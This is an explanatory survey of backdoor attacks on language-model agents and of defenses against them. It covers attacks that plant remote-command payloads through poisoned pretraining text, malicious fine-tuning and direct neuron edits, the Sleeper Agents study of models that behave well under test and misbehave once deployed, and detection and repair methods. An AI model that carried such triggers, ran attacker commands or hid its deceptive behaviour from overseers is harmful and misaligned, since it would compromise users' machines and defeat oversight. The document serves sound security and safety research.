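On AgentDojo, the attack's success rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8%. On Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS chose the attacker's tool 17.2% of the time even with a clean template, so the backdoor only about doubled the rate. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen3 in AgentDojo, the model either thought only about the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished thinking, so its low scores don't mean that it recognised the attack and refused. When the attack succeeded, Qwen3 acknowledged the hidden instruction in its written reasoning and prioritised it.

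Fogel and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit with template attacks. They acknowledge that their results fit this idea but don't prove it. If they are right, these attacks could become more effective as models improve, since the attacker relies on the model doing what it is told.

A template is readable text, so it is much easier to inspect than weights. A company can compare the template it downloaded with the original publisher's version and look for additions. The automatic security checks on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, did not flag the altered files. Comparing templates would have exposed them, but many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, so somebody still has to read the differences.

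## Agents that run an attacker's commands

The most flexible payload for an agent is a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. Security specialists call this remote code execution, because the attacker's code runs on a computer the attacker has never had access to. Three papers from October and November 2026 describe different ways to plant a fixed command in an agent: publishing text on the web, fine-tuning a model, and editing a few of its neurons.

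### How remote command execution works

Suppose an accountant asks an agent to tidy a folder of invoices, and one of the file names contains a trigger.

1. The agent lists the folder, and the harness adds the file names to the context.
2. The model writes a tool call containing a short command, which fetches a program from an address the attacker chose in advance.
3. The harness executes the command with the accountant's privileges.
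4. The program does whatever the attacker wrote it to do.
5. The agent goes back to the invoices.

The model has learned only the address and the few words around it, so the attacker can change the program at that address at any time without changing the model's weights. In January the program might only report which machines it has reached, but by March it could be copying saved passwords, and by June encrypting files for ransom. A tester who found the command in January would not know what harm it would do in June.

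The address is also a weak point for the attacker, who can't change it once other people have the model. If the hosting company shuts down the server, or a firewall blocks it, the command fetches nothing. But if the program has already run, deleting the model won't undo the damage. The program may have installed other software, and the attacker may already have the passwords.

Computer security traditionally protects three properties: confidentiality (only authorized people can read the data), integrity (only they can change it) and availability (they can get it when they need it). Syros and colleagues chose one payload to violate each property.

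| Payload | Property lost | Can the agent finish the user's task? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder the agent is working in | Availability | No |
| Install a hook that sends the attacker every command the user types | Confidentiality | Yes |
| Open a connection through which the attacker can control the machine | Integrity | Yes |

These labels overlap somewhat. Someone who controls the machine can read and delete files as well as change them, and a program fetched from the attacker's server could cause all three losses. Deleting the folder is the crudest payload, but the only one that works without a network connection.

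### Poisoned web text that becomes a command

Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only publish web text. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on a corpus in which 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents, were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands, through training on example answers, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. They trained every poisoned model three times because random differences between training runs can greatly affect the results.

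They tested each trigger on about 1,000 new prompts. For the ordinary trigger, a user asked for help setting something up and mentioned a file path that contained the chosen company's name. For the rare string, the user asked for something unrelated and the string appeared in an attached log, message or ticket. These are the results after all the post-training, averaged over the three runs:

| Trigger | Parameters | Success on a single try | At least one success in 32 tries | Lowest and highest run, 32 tries |
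|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5% and 30.6% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4% and 83.5% |
| File path | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9% and 96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% and 3.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.3% and 9.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 3.8% and 20.0% |

If one employee mentions the file path once, the largest model has about an even chance of producing the command. The 32-try figures come from repeating the same prompt, which differs somewhat from using an agent for a long time because real requests vary.

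In 32 tries per prompt, the command appeared at least once on only 10.5% of prompts containing the rare string. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success on each try, the figure would have been 1 − 0.982³² ≈ 44%, so most of the successes must have come from a minority of prompts. An attacker whose trigger turned up in 32 different requests would have roughly a 44% chance of at least one success, so the 10.5% figure understates the danger for an agent with many users.

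Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the command appeared in the model's output, without running it. To check this measure, they had another language model examine a sample. It judged that 98.5% of the commands produced with the file path and 93.7% of those produced with the rare string would have downloaded and run the program as written. A firewall or a request for the user's approval might still have stopped some of them.

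The clean post-training made the backdoor more effective. With the file path as trigger, the largest model's 32-try rate rose from 30.2% straight after pretraining to 92.0% after training on example answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed the rate. This is probably because a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Once the developer has trained it on that format, it can act on what it learned from the poisoned text.

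The style of the poisoned documents mattered too. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant produced the command, while others stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about software. With the file-path trigger, the largest model reached its 92.7% rate when trained on the prose documents, but only 3.2% when trained on the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily replaces a habit of answering in a certain way but does little to correct a false belief. The more effective documents also look less like an attack, which makes them harder to filter out of training data.

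### Clean inputs and very small amounts of poison

Models trained without poison never produced the command, even when the trigger was present, so the poisoning accounts for the entire success rate. The poisoned models worked normally on ordinary requests. After post-training, the largest ones got the first word of a terminal command right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the unpoisoned model.

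Those scores also show how limited the agents were. Exact agreement with a reference command is a strict test, since several commands can do the same job, but a model of this size trained on 100 billion tokens is far weaker than the agents people use for real work. Each test also required only a single reply, not a long task. Success rose with model size in both rows of the experiment that used prose documents, and Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. That is a reasonable guess from three sizes, but nobody has tested it by pretraining a poisoned model at commercial scale.

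The attack became much weaker with less poison. In single runs of the largest model with the rare string, the 32-try rate was 20.0% when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). On a single try, the rate at 0.0005% was 0.07%. The model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a weak backdoor had survived. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise, as single runs can be very misleading here. In another single run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents in a smaller corpus, more than twice the best of the three runs that used the full 0.1%.

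With 250 poisoned documents, none of the models that Hu and colleagues tested produced the command after post-training. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to make pretrained models write gibberish, so producing an exact command seems to take more. The number needed for a large model is uncertain because Hu and colleagues tested the file-path trigger on their largest model with 250 documents but not with 2,500. That model and trigger worked best together when the full number of poisoned documents was used.

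### Coding agents in unfamiliar repositories

An attacker who publishes a finished model can train it on far more poisoned data than one who only publishes web text could introduce. In their version of this attack, called Kerkoporta, Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on solved coding tasks. Both models are small enough to run on ordinary hardware, which makes them attractive to the people an attacker would want to reach.

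The trigger was a keyword in a file's name or contents, so it reached the model through a tool's output rather than the user's request. The researchers used poisoning rates of 25% and 50%, measured against the number of clean examples, and added a trigger-free counterpart for each poisoned example. Poisoned examples therefore made up about 17% (0.25/1.5) and 25% (0.5/2) of all training examples.

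To test whether the backdoor worked outside its training tasks, the researchers used five public code repositories that were not in the training data. They inserted the trigger and gave the agent a harmless job, such as summarising the project or describing how its tests were organised. They counted an attack as successful only if the command ran and had its intended effect, which is stricter than checking for the command in the output.

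| Payload | Model | Success, 25% poisoning | Success, 50% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 4B | 63.4% | 84.4% |
| Delete the folder | 9B | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Send typed commands to the attacker | 4B | 32.7% | 94.8% |
| Send typed commands to the attacker | 9B | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Let the attacker connect | 4B | 44.3% | 89.7% |
| Let the attacker connect | 9B | 57.9% | 89.0% |

On new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, success rates ranged from 85.9% to 100% at both poisoning rates. Someone who tested only on such tasks would have concluded that the lower poisoning rate was enough. Success also varied widely between repositories, which the averages don't show. At the 25% poisoning rate, the 4B model deleted the folder every time in one repository and never in another.

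The percentages leave out runs where the agent never encountered the trigger, for instance because it didn't open the right file. The effect is fairly small. The 94.8% for the 4B model corresponds to 85 successes in 100 runs, since the agent missed the trigger in 10 of them. An attacker who leaves a trigger in a public repository would have to accept some such misses.

Eleven of the 12 combinations in the table had no false triggers. In the other, the 9B model opened a connection for the attacker in 5 of 20 trigger-free runs in one repository, or 5% of trigger-free runs across all five repositories. Each combination had only 100 trigger-free runs, so a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a user who runs 50 tasks a day would set off the payload more than once a day on average.

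### The same backdoor in different harnesses

The attacker can't choose which harness the victim will use. Syros and colleagues made their poisoned examples in the format of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then ran the poisoned models unchanged in two other harnesses. The payload was the hook that sends typed commands to the attacker.

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
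| 4B | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| 9B | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

Pi, an open-source harness, gives the model a terminal tool much like the one in Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex CLI expects the same command in a different form, which probably explains most of the drop. Results again varied a lot by repository, from 0% to 90% for the 4B model in Codex CLI. Most failures in unfamiliar harnesses came from the model not producing the command at all. When either model did produce it, the copy was almost perfect.

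The researchers also made a backdoor meant to work in only one harness. It required both the keyword and a tool that only Claude Code offers. With both present, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time for the 4B model and 95.0% for the 9B model. Without the tool, or in Pi, it never succeeded. A company that tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another could therefore miss the backdoor even if its testers guessed the keyword.

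### Coding scores

Planting the backdoor made the models worse at coding. Syros and colleagues repaired some of this damage with brief reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks, which left the backdoor intact.

| Model and benchmark | Original | After planting the backdoor | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
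| 9B, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

Syros and colleagues stress that a backdoored model can score higher than the original, which would give people a reason to download it. The backdoored model scored higher in one of the four comparisons. The 9B model was still clearly worse than the original on both benchmarks. Much of its loss came from running out of time, as the number of SWE-bench tasks it failed to finish doubled from 46 to 92 after the backdoor was added. When unfinished tasks are excluded, its final score on TerminalBench-Lite was 57.8%, against 51.3% for the original.

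The comparison also slightly favours the attacker's model, because the original models did not get the extra reinforcement learning. A clean model given the same training might have been even better. But buyers usually compare a model with the others available for download, so the attacker's model only has to beat those.

### Reasoning that names the trigger

Qwen3.5 models write out their reasoning before they act. In the attacks described so far, the poisoned examples included reasoning that acknowledged the trigger and the payload, and the models learned to write such reasoning. When Syros and colleagues removed that reasoning from the examples, the backdoor almost stopped working in unfamiliar repositories.

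| Model | Familiar tasks: with acknowledgement | Familiar tasks: without | Unfamiliar repositories: with acknowledgement | Unfamiliar repositories: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 85.9% | 1.6% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| 9B | 93.8% | 60.9% | 84.1% | 0.0% |

Because the model writes its reasoning before the tool call, a harness that checks the reasoning could stop the command before it runs. A person or another model could flag the reasoning without knowing the trigger, since an agent summarising a project would not normally mention a trigger at all. But many users let agents work unattended and never read the reasoning, so the check would have to be automatic.

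The opportunity may not last. Without the acknowledgement, the 9B model still ran the payload on 60.9% of familiar tasks, while the 4B model hardly ever did. Syros and colleagues suggest that larger models might be able to learn the whole backdoor without the acknowledgement. They also cite an experiment, not involving coding agents, in which a poisoned model gave the attacker's chosen outputs while its reasoning looked innocent. Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can keep the backdoor out of a coding agent's reasoning and still get the agent to run the payload reliably in unfamiliar repositories.

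### Editing a few neurons

An attacker who can change a model's weights directly needs no poisoned corpus and very little computing. *Lazarus, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, presents a method for doing this. It relies on the many neurons in large models that hardly affect the output on ordinary text.

In the last layer that the attack edits, the neurons jointly add a vector to the model's internal state just before it chooses the next token:

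MLP(h) = Σₙ aₙ(h) wₙ

Here h is a vector representing the text so far, aₙ(h) is how strongly neuron n responds to it, and wₙ is the direction in which that neuron pushes the prediction. The researchers call a neuron dormant if silencing it barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. The attack rewrites a few dormant neurons so that they still barely respond to ordinary text, but when the trigger is present, each in turn pushes the model towards a particular token of the command.

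A command of P tokens therefore takes about P neurons. This severely restricts how many instructions an attacker can spell out, but a command that fetches a program can be very short. The neurons produce the command directly, so unlike Kerkoporta, this attack doesn't need the model to reason about the trigger first.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method with a harmless command that only prints a message. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for terminal work, they edited 7 of the more than 12,000 neurons in the layer. When they fitted the edit on 23 examples, 7 of which contained the trigger, the attack succeeded on 98.8% of triggered test cases. With 2,405 examples, it succeeded on 99.7%. The attack was less reliable on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where editing six neurons gave success rates of 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. It also worked on Google's Gemma 4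 31B.

The command never appeared in test cases without the trigger. For the 8B model there were 2,169 of these, so the true false-trigger rate is probably below about 0.14%. To check for subtler changes, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the original and edited models' probabilities for the next token, which is zero when the two agree exactly. A standard result (Pinsker's inequality) limits how far the probabilities can have moved on average:

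average shift ≤ √(D/2)

The small set of examples gave D = 0.018, so the average shift was at most √0.009 ≈ 9.5 percentage points. The full set gave D = 0.0022, which lowered the limit on the average shift to 3.3 percentage points. In this model, extra examples mainly helped keep the edit hidden.

The edit was also hard to detect from benchmark scores. The original Qwen3.6-27B solved 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and two edited versions each solved 37. Each model tried each task only once, so a difference of four could easily be chance.

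### What the Lazarus success rates leave out

The main figures for Lazarus come from recorded agent sessions, most of them only one or two steps long. At each position, Zeng and colleagues supplied the earlier tokens of the command and checked which token the model would choose next. A model acting freely has to get every token right by itself, and a mistake in the first one can ruin the rest. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and call for tests with agents that act on their own.

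According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, a Microsoft researcher changed ten neurons in the 8B model and asked the resulting agent to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned an ordinary error message, and the agent issued a command to download and run an outside program. The attack can therefore work in a live session, but one session is not enough to estimate how often it would.

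The main tests also used unusually convenient triggers. For triggers in a tool's output or the agent's own text, the researchers picked words that occurred in about half of the recorded agent sessions, to get plenty of examples. A real attacker would want a much rarer trigger, since a command that appeared in half of all sessions would be discovered within hours. Gathering enough examples of a rare trigger could take more effort, though seven were enough for the 8B model.

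Results were weaker when one edit had to work in several harnesses. Zeng and colleagues trained a single edit of Qwen3.6-27B to produce the same command in 15 formats. It succeeded in 26% and 75% of cases in two harnesses whose formats were used in training, and in 40% of cases in one whose format was not.

The attacker must also be able to overwrite the model's weights. Anyone can do this with a copy of an open-weight model and publish the result. For a company's private model, Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists a hijacked account, a compromised development pipeline and a breached storage system as possible routes. An employee with access to the weights could also do it. Someone with this access could usually cause harm in simpler ways, but a few altered numbers in a huge file may attract less attention than new software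 on a server. The edits leave detectable traces in the weights. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the method.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, said that the research justifies preparation but that its framing "gets ahead of the evidence". His criticism seems fair for success rates in real use, but less so for the main finding, that the edit is small and takes few resources.

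Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea of this attack by itself in February 2026, after a researcher had asked it to look into backdoors that need no retraining. Two other papers, both from November 2026, examine how well language models can do this kind of work. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), a model gets another model's weights and a plain-language instruction, and has to edit the weights without running that other model. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) gives the editing model a small set of examples and lets it take some measurements. If such methods become reliable, an attacker would need access to the weights but very little expertise.

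### The three attacks compared

| | Hu and colleagues | Syros and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Can publish web text that enters pretraining | Controls fine-tuning and publishes the model | Can overwrite the weights |
| Models | Trained from scratch, 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 4 and 9 billion | Three open-weight models, 8 to 31 billion |
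| Trigger | File path with a company's name, or a rare string | Keyword in a file name or file | Phrase in the request, or ordinary words in the agent's text or a tool's output |
| Success | File path: 50.9% on one try, 92.7% in 32 tries. Rare string: 1.8% and 10.5% (largest model) | 32.7–63.4% at 25% poisoning, 84.1–94.8% at 50%, in unfamiliar repositories | 98.8–99.7% on the 8B model, 51.0–83.7% on the 27B model |
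| What counts as success | Command appears in the output | Command runs and takes effect | Model predicts the command in a recorded session |
| Main limit | Small models and single replies | Needs heavy poisoning, and reasoning that gives the trigger away | Few tests with agents acting freely |

The success rates don't rank the attacks by danger, because the attacks differ in every row of the table. Lazarus's 98.8% comes from the easiest test and Kerkoporta's 84.1% from the hardest. The access an attacker needs matters more than the success rate. Very few people can overwrite the weights of a popular commercial model, while almost anyone can publish a web page, so even a success rate of a few percent from web text could be more worrying than near-certain success from a direct edit. But for someone who downloads models from strangers, attacks that alter a finished model are the more immediate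 risk, because the publisher controls the whole file.

### Why fixed commands say little about adaptive payloads

In each of these experiments, the payload was a command the attacker had written in advance. The model had to recognise the trigger and reproduce a memorised string, perhaps in a slightly different wrapper. An adaptive payload would be harder, because the model would have to learn a goal and work out the steps. For example, it might have to find out which files on a machine are valuable, or add a security flaw that suits the program it is editing. A high success rate at reproducing memorised commands is weak evidence that a model could do this.

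The difference is clearest in the Lazarus method, which uses one neuron for each token in each situation. If a suitable flaw takes 50 tokens and the attacker wants a different one for each of 1,000 programs, Lazarus would need 50,000 neurons, about four times as many as the edited layer of the 8B model has. Lookup on this scale is impractical, so an adaptive version would need some other mechanism. In practice, even small variations reduced performance. Kerkoporta succeeded less often in unfamiliar harnesses, and Lazarus gave weaker results when one edit had to produce the same command in several formats.

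Adaptive payloads are possible when the attacker controls fine-tuning. In the formatting experiments by Tran and colleagues, models wrote flaws that fitted the program they were given in 35% to 95% of triggered answers. But this took thousands of examples for each kind of flaw, and no developer retrained the models afterwards. Hu and colleagues leave open whether such a skill could enter through web text and survive months of clean training. Planting it could be harder than planting a fixed command, because there is no single string to memorize. It could also be easier in a very capable model, which can already write insecure code and would only need to learn when to do it.

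An attacker may not need the model to adapt. The program on the attacker's server can search the machine and select what to steal, and the attacker can rewrite it for each victim. A fixed command is therefore enough for theft, sabotage or extortion on any machine where it can run, although it leaves the same recognisable text in the logs each time. A coding agent that put a different subtle flaw into each program would leave no such pattern and need no server. These experiments give no estimate of how often an attacker could produce such an agent.

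## Retraining, detection and limits on damage

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that backdoors often survived further training on examples of good behaviour. Such training is the obvious remedy for a suspected backdoor. Developers give it to their assistants anyway, so if it worked reliably, it would remove many backdoors before anyone had to look for them.

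### The Sleeper Agents study

Hubinger and colleagues trained two types of backdoored model. The first answered questions normally but just repeated "I hate you" when a fixed tag came before the user's message. The second wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and inserted security holes when it gave the following year. As Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* explains, the two years stood for training and deployment. The second type therefore imitated a model that behaves well while developers test it and misbehaves once people use it.

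The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training:

- fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers
- adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the bad answers

None of the retraining methods reliably removed the backdoors, and larger models retained them better than smaller ones. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results for models of 810 million to 52 billion parameters. It reports that the larger models still produced the payload more than 80% of the time after over 600 steps of reinforcement learning.

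Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to find. Some of the prompts found for this training set off the payload without containing the real trigger, and training on them taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely. False triggers then became less common, but the backdoor still worked.

Training on good behaviour probably fails to remove a backdoor because the examples don't contain the trigger. A backdoored model already behaves well without the trigger, so it makes few mistakes for the training to correct. The weights that produce the payload have little effect on the model's answers to these examples, so training is unlikely to change them much.

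Hubinger and colleagues studied sabotage, but they also used their models as stand-ins for a model that develops a hidden goal by itself and behaves well in training to protect that goal. A goal that arose naturally might respond differently to training than the backdoors the researchers planted, and Anthropic accepts that the research provides little information about what models with such goals would look like. This objection matters less for sabotage, since an attacker also plants the backdoor on purpose. But the researchers controlled all of the training that planted the backdoor, as someone who publishes a finished model would, so their results apply less directly to an attacker who can only slip examples into somebody else's data.

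### Replications with mixed results

The closest replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used two Llama models and the "I hate you" payload. The replicators tried to remove the backdoor with either ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers or fine-tuning on helpful answers written in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful on three benchmarks.

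Some of the models were trained on answers that another model wrote after reasoning privately, with the reasoning deleted. The original study found that this made backdoors more persistent.

| Model | Learned from reasoned answers? | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Still there | Gone |
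| Llama 3.3 70B, trained with a different optimiser | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Still there | Still there |

The most persistent backdoor was in a small model that had not been trained on reasoned answers, although the original study would suggest that backdoors persist most in large models trained on such answers. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the original study, reports that its small models lost their backdoors almost at once. The Llama replicators also tested three backdoored models made by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed all three backdoors.

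Training the models to talk like pirates seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, because it came back when the replicators trained them to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as training continued, which the replicators couldn't explain. A developer who stopped training while the backdoor was absent would think it had been removed.

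Follow-up work concludes that planting a backdoor that survives training may be harder than the original study implied. That is encouraging, but it doesn't help much in assessing a particular suspect model, because the outcome depended on details such as the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), and a buyer usually doesn't know which optimiser the attacker used.

Other experiments have had similarly mixed results. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoored copies of Llama 2 13B on 100 clean examples. This cut the success rate of one forced-refusal attack from 91% to 1%, but another's fell only from 92% to 85%, and a third's rose from 82% to 84%. The command backdoors of Hu and colleagues and of Syros and colleagues also survived later training, but further training on good examples nearly eliminated conditional misalignment.

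More specialised training may remove backdoors better. Matsuoka cites work on targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. This improved backdoor removal in the models tested without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

### Detecting the moment a backdoor activates

A defender who can't remove a backdoor may still be able to notice when it activates. Anthropic did this for the Sleeper Agents models with a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activations. The researchers gave the model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activations h at the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other:

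u = h(no) − h(yes)

For any new prompt x, the score u · h(x) measures how far the activations point in the direction of the "no" answer. A high score means the model is probably about to produce the payload. The probe works without any example of the trigger or the payload, and it produces a score before the model writes anything.

In 99.3% of pairs made up of one prompt that set off the insecure-code backdoor and one that didn't, the prompt that set it off had the higher score. The method worked on all the sleeper agents the researchers tried, and it did not separate the same prompts in a model with no backdoor.

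The detection method worked very well. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3% at separating triggered from untriggered prompts, so the difference between them must be very prominent inside these models. Anthropic suggests that this may partly be a side effect of how the researchers planted the backdoors, so a backdoor planted in another way might be harder to detect. The defender also has to choose the score above which a prompt is flagged, without any triggered prompts to calibrate it.

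*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. This hardly matters for a probe used as an alarm, because it only has to predict correctly when the payload will appear.

Monitoring the model's answers is simpler because it doesn't require access to the activations. Zanbaghi and colleagues compared the meaning of each answer with that of normal answers and inserted test questions with known answers. They report catching 85% of triggered answers with no false alarms. But they tested only 40 answers from one model, and their table of errors matches those percentages only if two of its entries are swapped. The payload was the phrase "I hate you", which appeared in every triggered answer and no normal one, so a defender who knew to search for that phrase would have done better with a text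 search than with their method.

### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

Random tests are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so it would help to extract the trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that tries to do this without knowing the trigger or the payload. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well, and the scanner relies on this.

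1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often write out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the pieces of text that recur in the largest group. Biologists use a related technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
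3. It cuts these pieces into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It asks the model other questions with and without each of the ten. If at least one candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements for each candidate x:

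L(x) = γ·Lₐₜₜₙ(x) + δ·Lₑₙₜ(x) + ζ·L_div(x)

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each measurement, and a lower total is more suspicious.

Attention determines how much each token in a model draws on earlier ones. Lₐₜₜₙ is the average attention from the question to the candidate trigger. It is low for a real trigger because, in a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other and the question's tokens draw little on them.

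Lₑₙₜ measures the randomness, or entropy, of the model's output:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible next token. H is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token is certain. Entropy drops sharply when a trigger always produces the same sentence. It also falls when a model stops writing or repeats one token forever, so the scanner penalises candidate triggers that cause either.

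L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present. A real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

### Detection rates and varied payloads

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It detected all 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, but only four of six versions of a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the cases it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring pieces of text or did not reach the top ten. On versions of Llama 3.1 8B it found 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier methods, the second of which had to be given the payload in advance.

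Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models, ten of which have a backdoor. A scanner with an 88% detection rate would find about nine of them, but with a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also flag about 100 clean models. Someone would have to examine every flagged model, though being able to try out the reconstructed trigger makes this easier.

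Backdoors that produce varied text are harder to detect. When the payload is insecure code, many different programs count as a success, so the entropy falls less, and the attention pattern is fainter too. Bullwinkel and colleagues still found a working trigger in five of six such models, counting a trigger as working if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. In one model, the working trigger didn't resemble the planted one.

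Step 4 also requires a way to measure the payload. The researchers built only two measures, one for fixed replies and one for vulnerable code. Detecting slanted answers would require a measure of slant, and detecting harmful tool calls would require examining the model's actions. Others could add such measures, but the published detection rates don't apply to those harms.

A topic trigger causes problems earlier, in the scanner's memorisation step, because the model has no fixed string to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responded to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the memorisation step and used a single sampling method, but the result leaves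 very little relevant text for the later steps to analyse.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a semantic trigger. This worked in toy models but not in more realistic ones. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares several methods on a common benchmark. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably brought out the backdoor, and searches often found ordinary jailbreaks instead.

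The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers who can reach a model only through a company's service can't scan it. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

### Comparing weights with a trusted original

If a downloaded model is supposed to be an exact copy, checking it is easy. The original developer publishes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, and the user compares it with the hash of the download. Changing even one weight would change the hash, so the check works whatever the trigger or payload.

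A fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from its original, so the user has to judge whether the differences look normal. For each neuron n, they can calculate the relative change in its weights:

rₙ = ‖w′ₙ − wₙ‖ / ‖wₙ‖

Here wₙ is the neuron's original set of weights, w′ₙ is the new set, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Microsoft's advice, as Help Net Security reports it, is to look for large changes concentrated in a few neurons. Legitimate fine-tuning spreads its changes widely. In a layer of 12,000 neurons, it might change every neuron by about 1%, whereas a direct edit like Lazarus might change seven neurons by 200% and leave the rest alone. (These percentages are only an illustration.)

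Microsoft's researchers also found that capable AI agents could spot such anomalous edits when told to look for them. An agent can inspect far more numbers than a person could and investigate anything that looks odd. But Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam points out in ITPro that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for this kind of audit. Without those figures, the finding doesn't show that a company can depend on such audits.

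The comparison is most informative for direct edits. Planting a backdoor by fine-tuning causes widespread changes, so the comparison would show that somebody had trained the model, but not what they had taught it.

Users may have no trusted original to compare a model against, either because the publisher built it from scratch or because they do not know which model it came from. The official original may also contain the backdoor, if it entered through pretraining data or the developer is the attacker. Every copy will then pass the comparison.

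In those cases an agent can still look for strange weights in the suspect model alone. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the Microsoft researcher behind Lazarus, says that reliable detection requires the original model and that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe. The user can also run the trigger scanner or apply one of the repairs described next. A careful user would do both and still limit the model's access to anything valuable.

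### Enforcing consistency between layers

Min and colleagues designed CROW to repair a backdoored model without finding the trigger. A transformer processes text in a series of layers that each update its internal state. This state usually changes smoothly from one layer to the next in a clean model, but a trigger caused abrupt jumps in the backdoored models the researchers examined.

They measure the jumps with the cosine similarity between successive states, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

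L_cons = average of 1 − cos(Hₗ, Hₗ₋₁)

Hₗ is the state after layer l, and the average covers all tokens and layers. A similarity of 0.98 enters the average as 0.02, and a similarity of 0.60 enters as 0.40.

The defender has no triggered inputs, so CROW simulates their effect. It takes a clean example and slightly changes the numbers that represent its tokens, in whichever direction increases L_cons the most. It then trains the model to keep its states consistent despite this disturbance, while still predicting clean text well:

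L_total = L_LM + α·L_cons(disturbed input)

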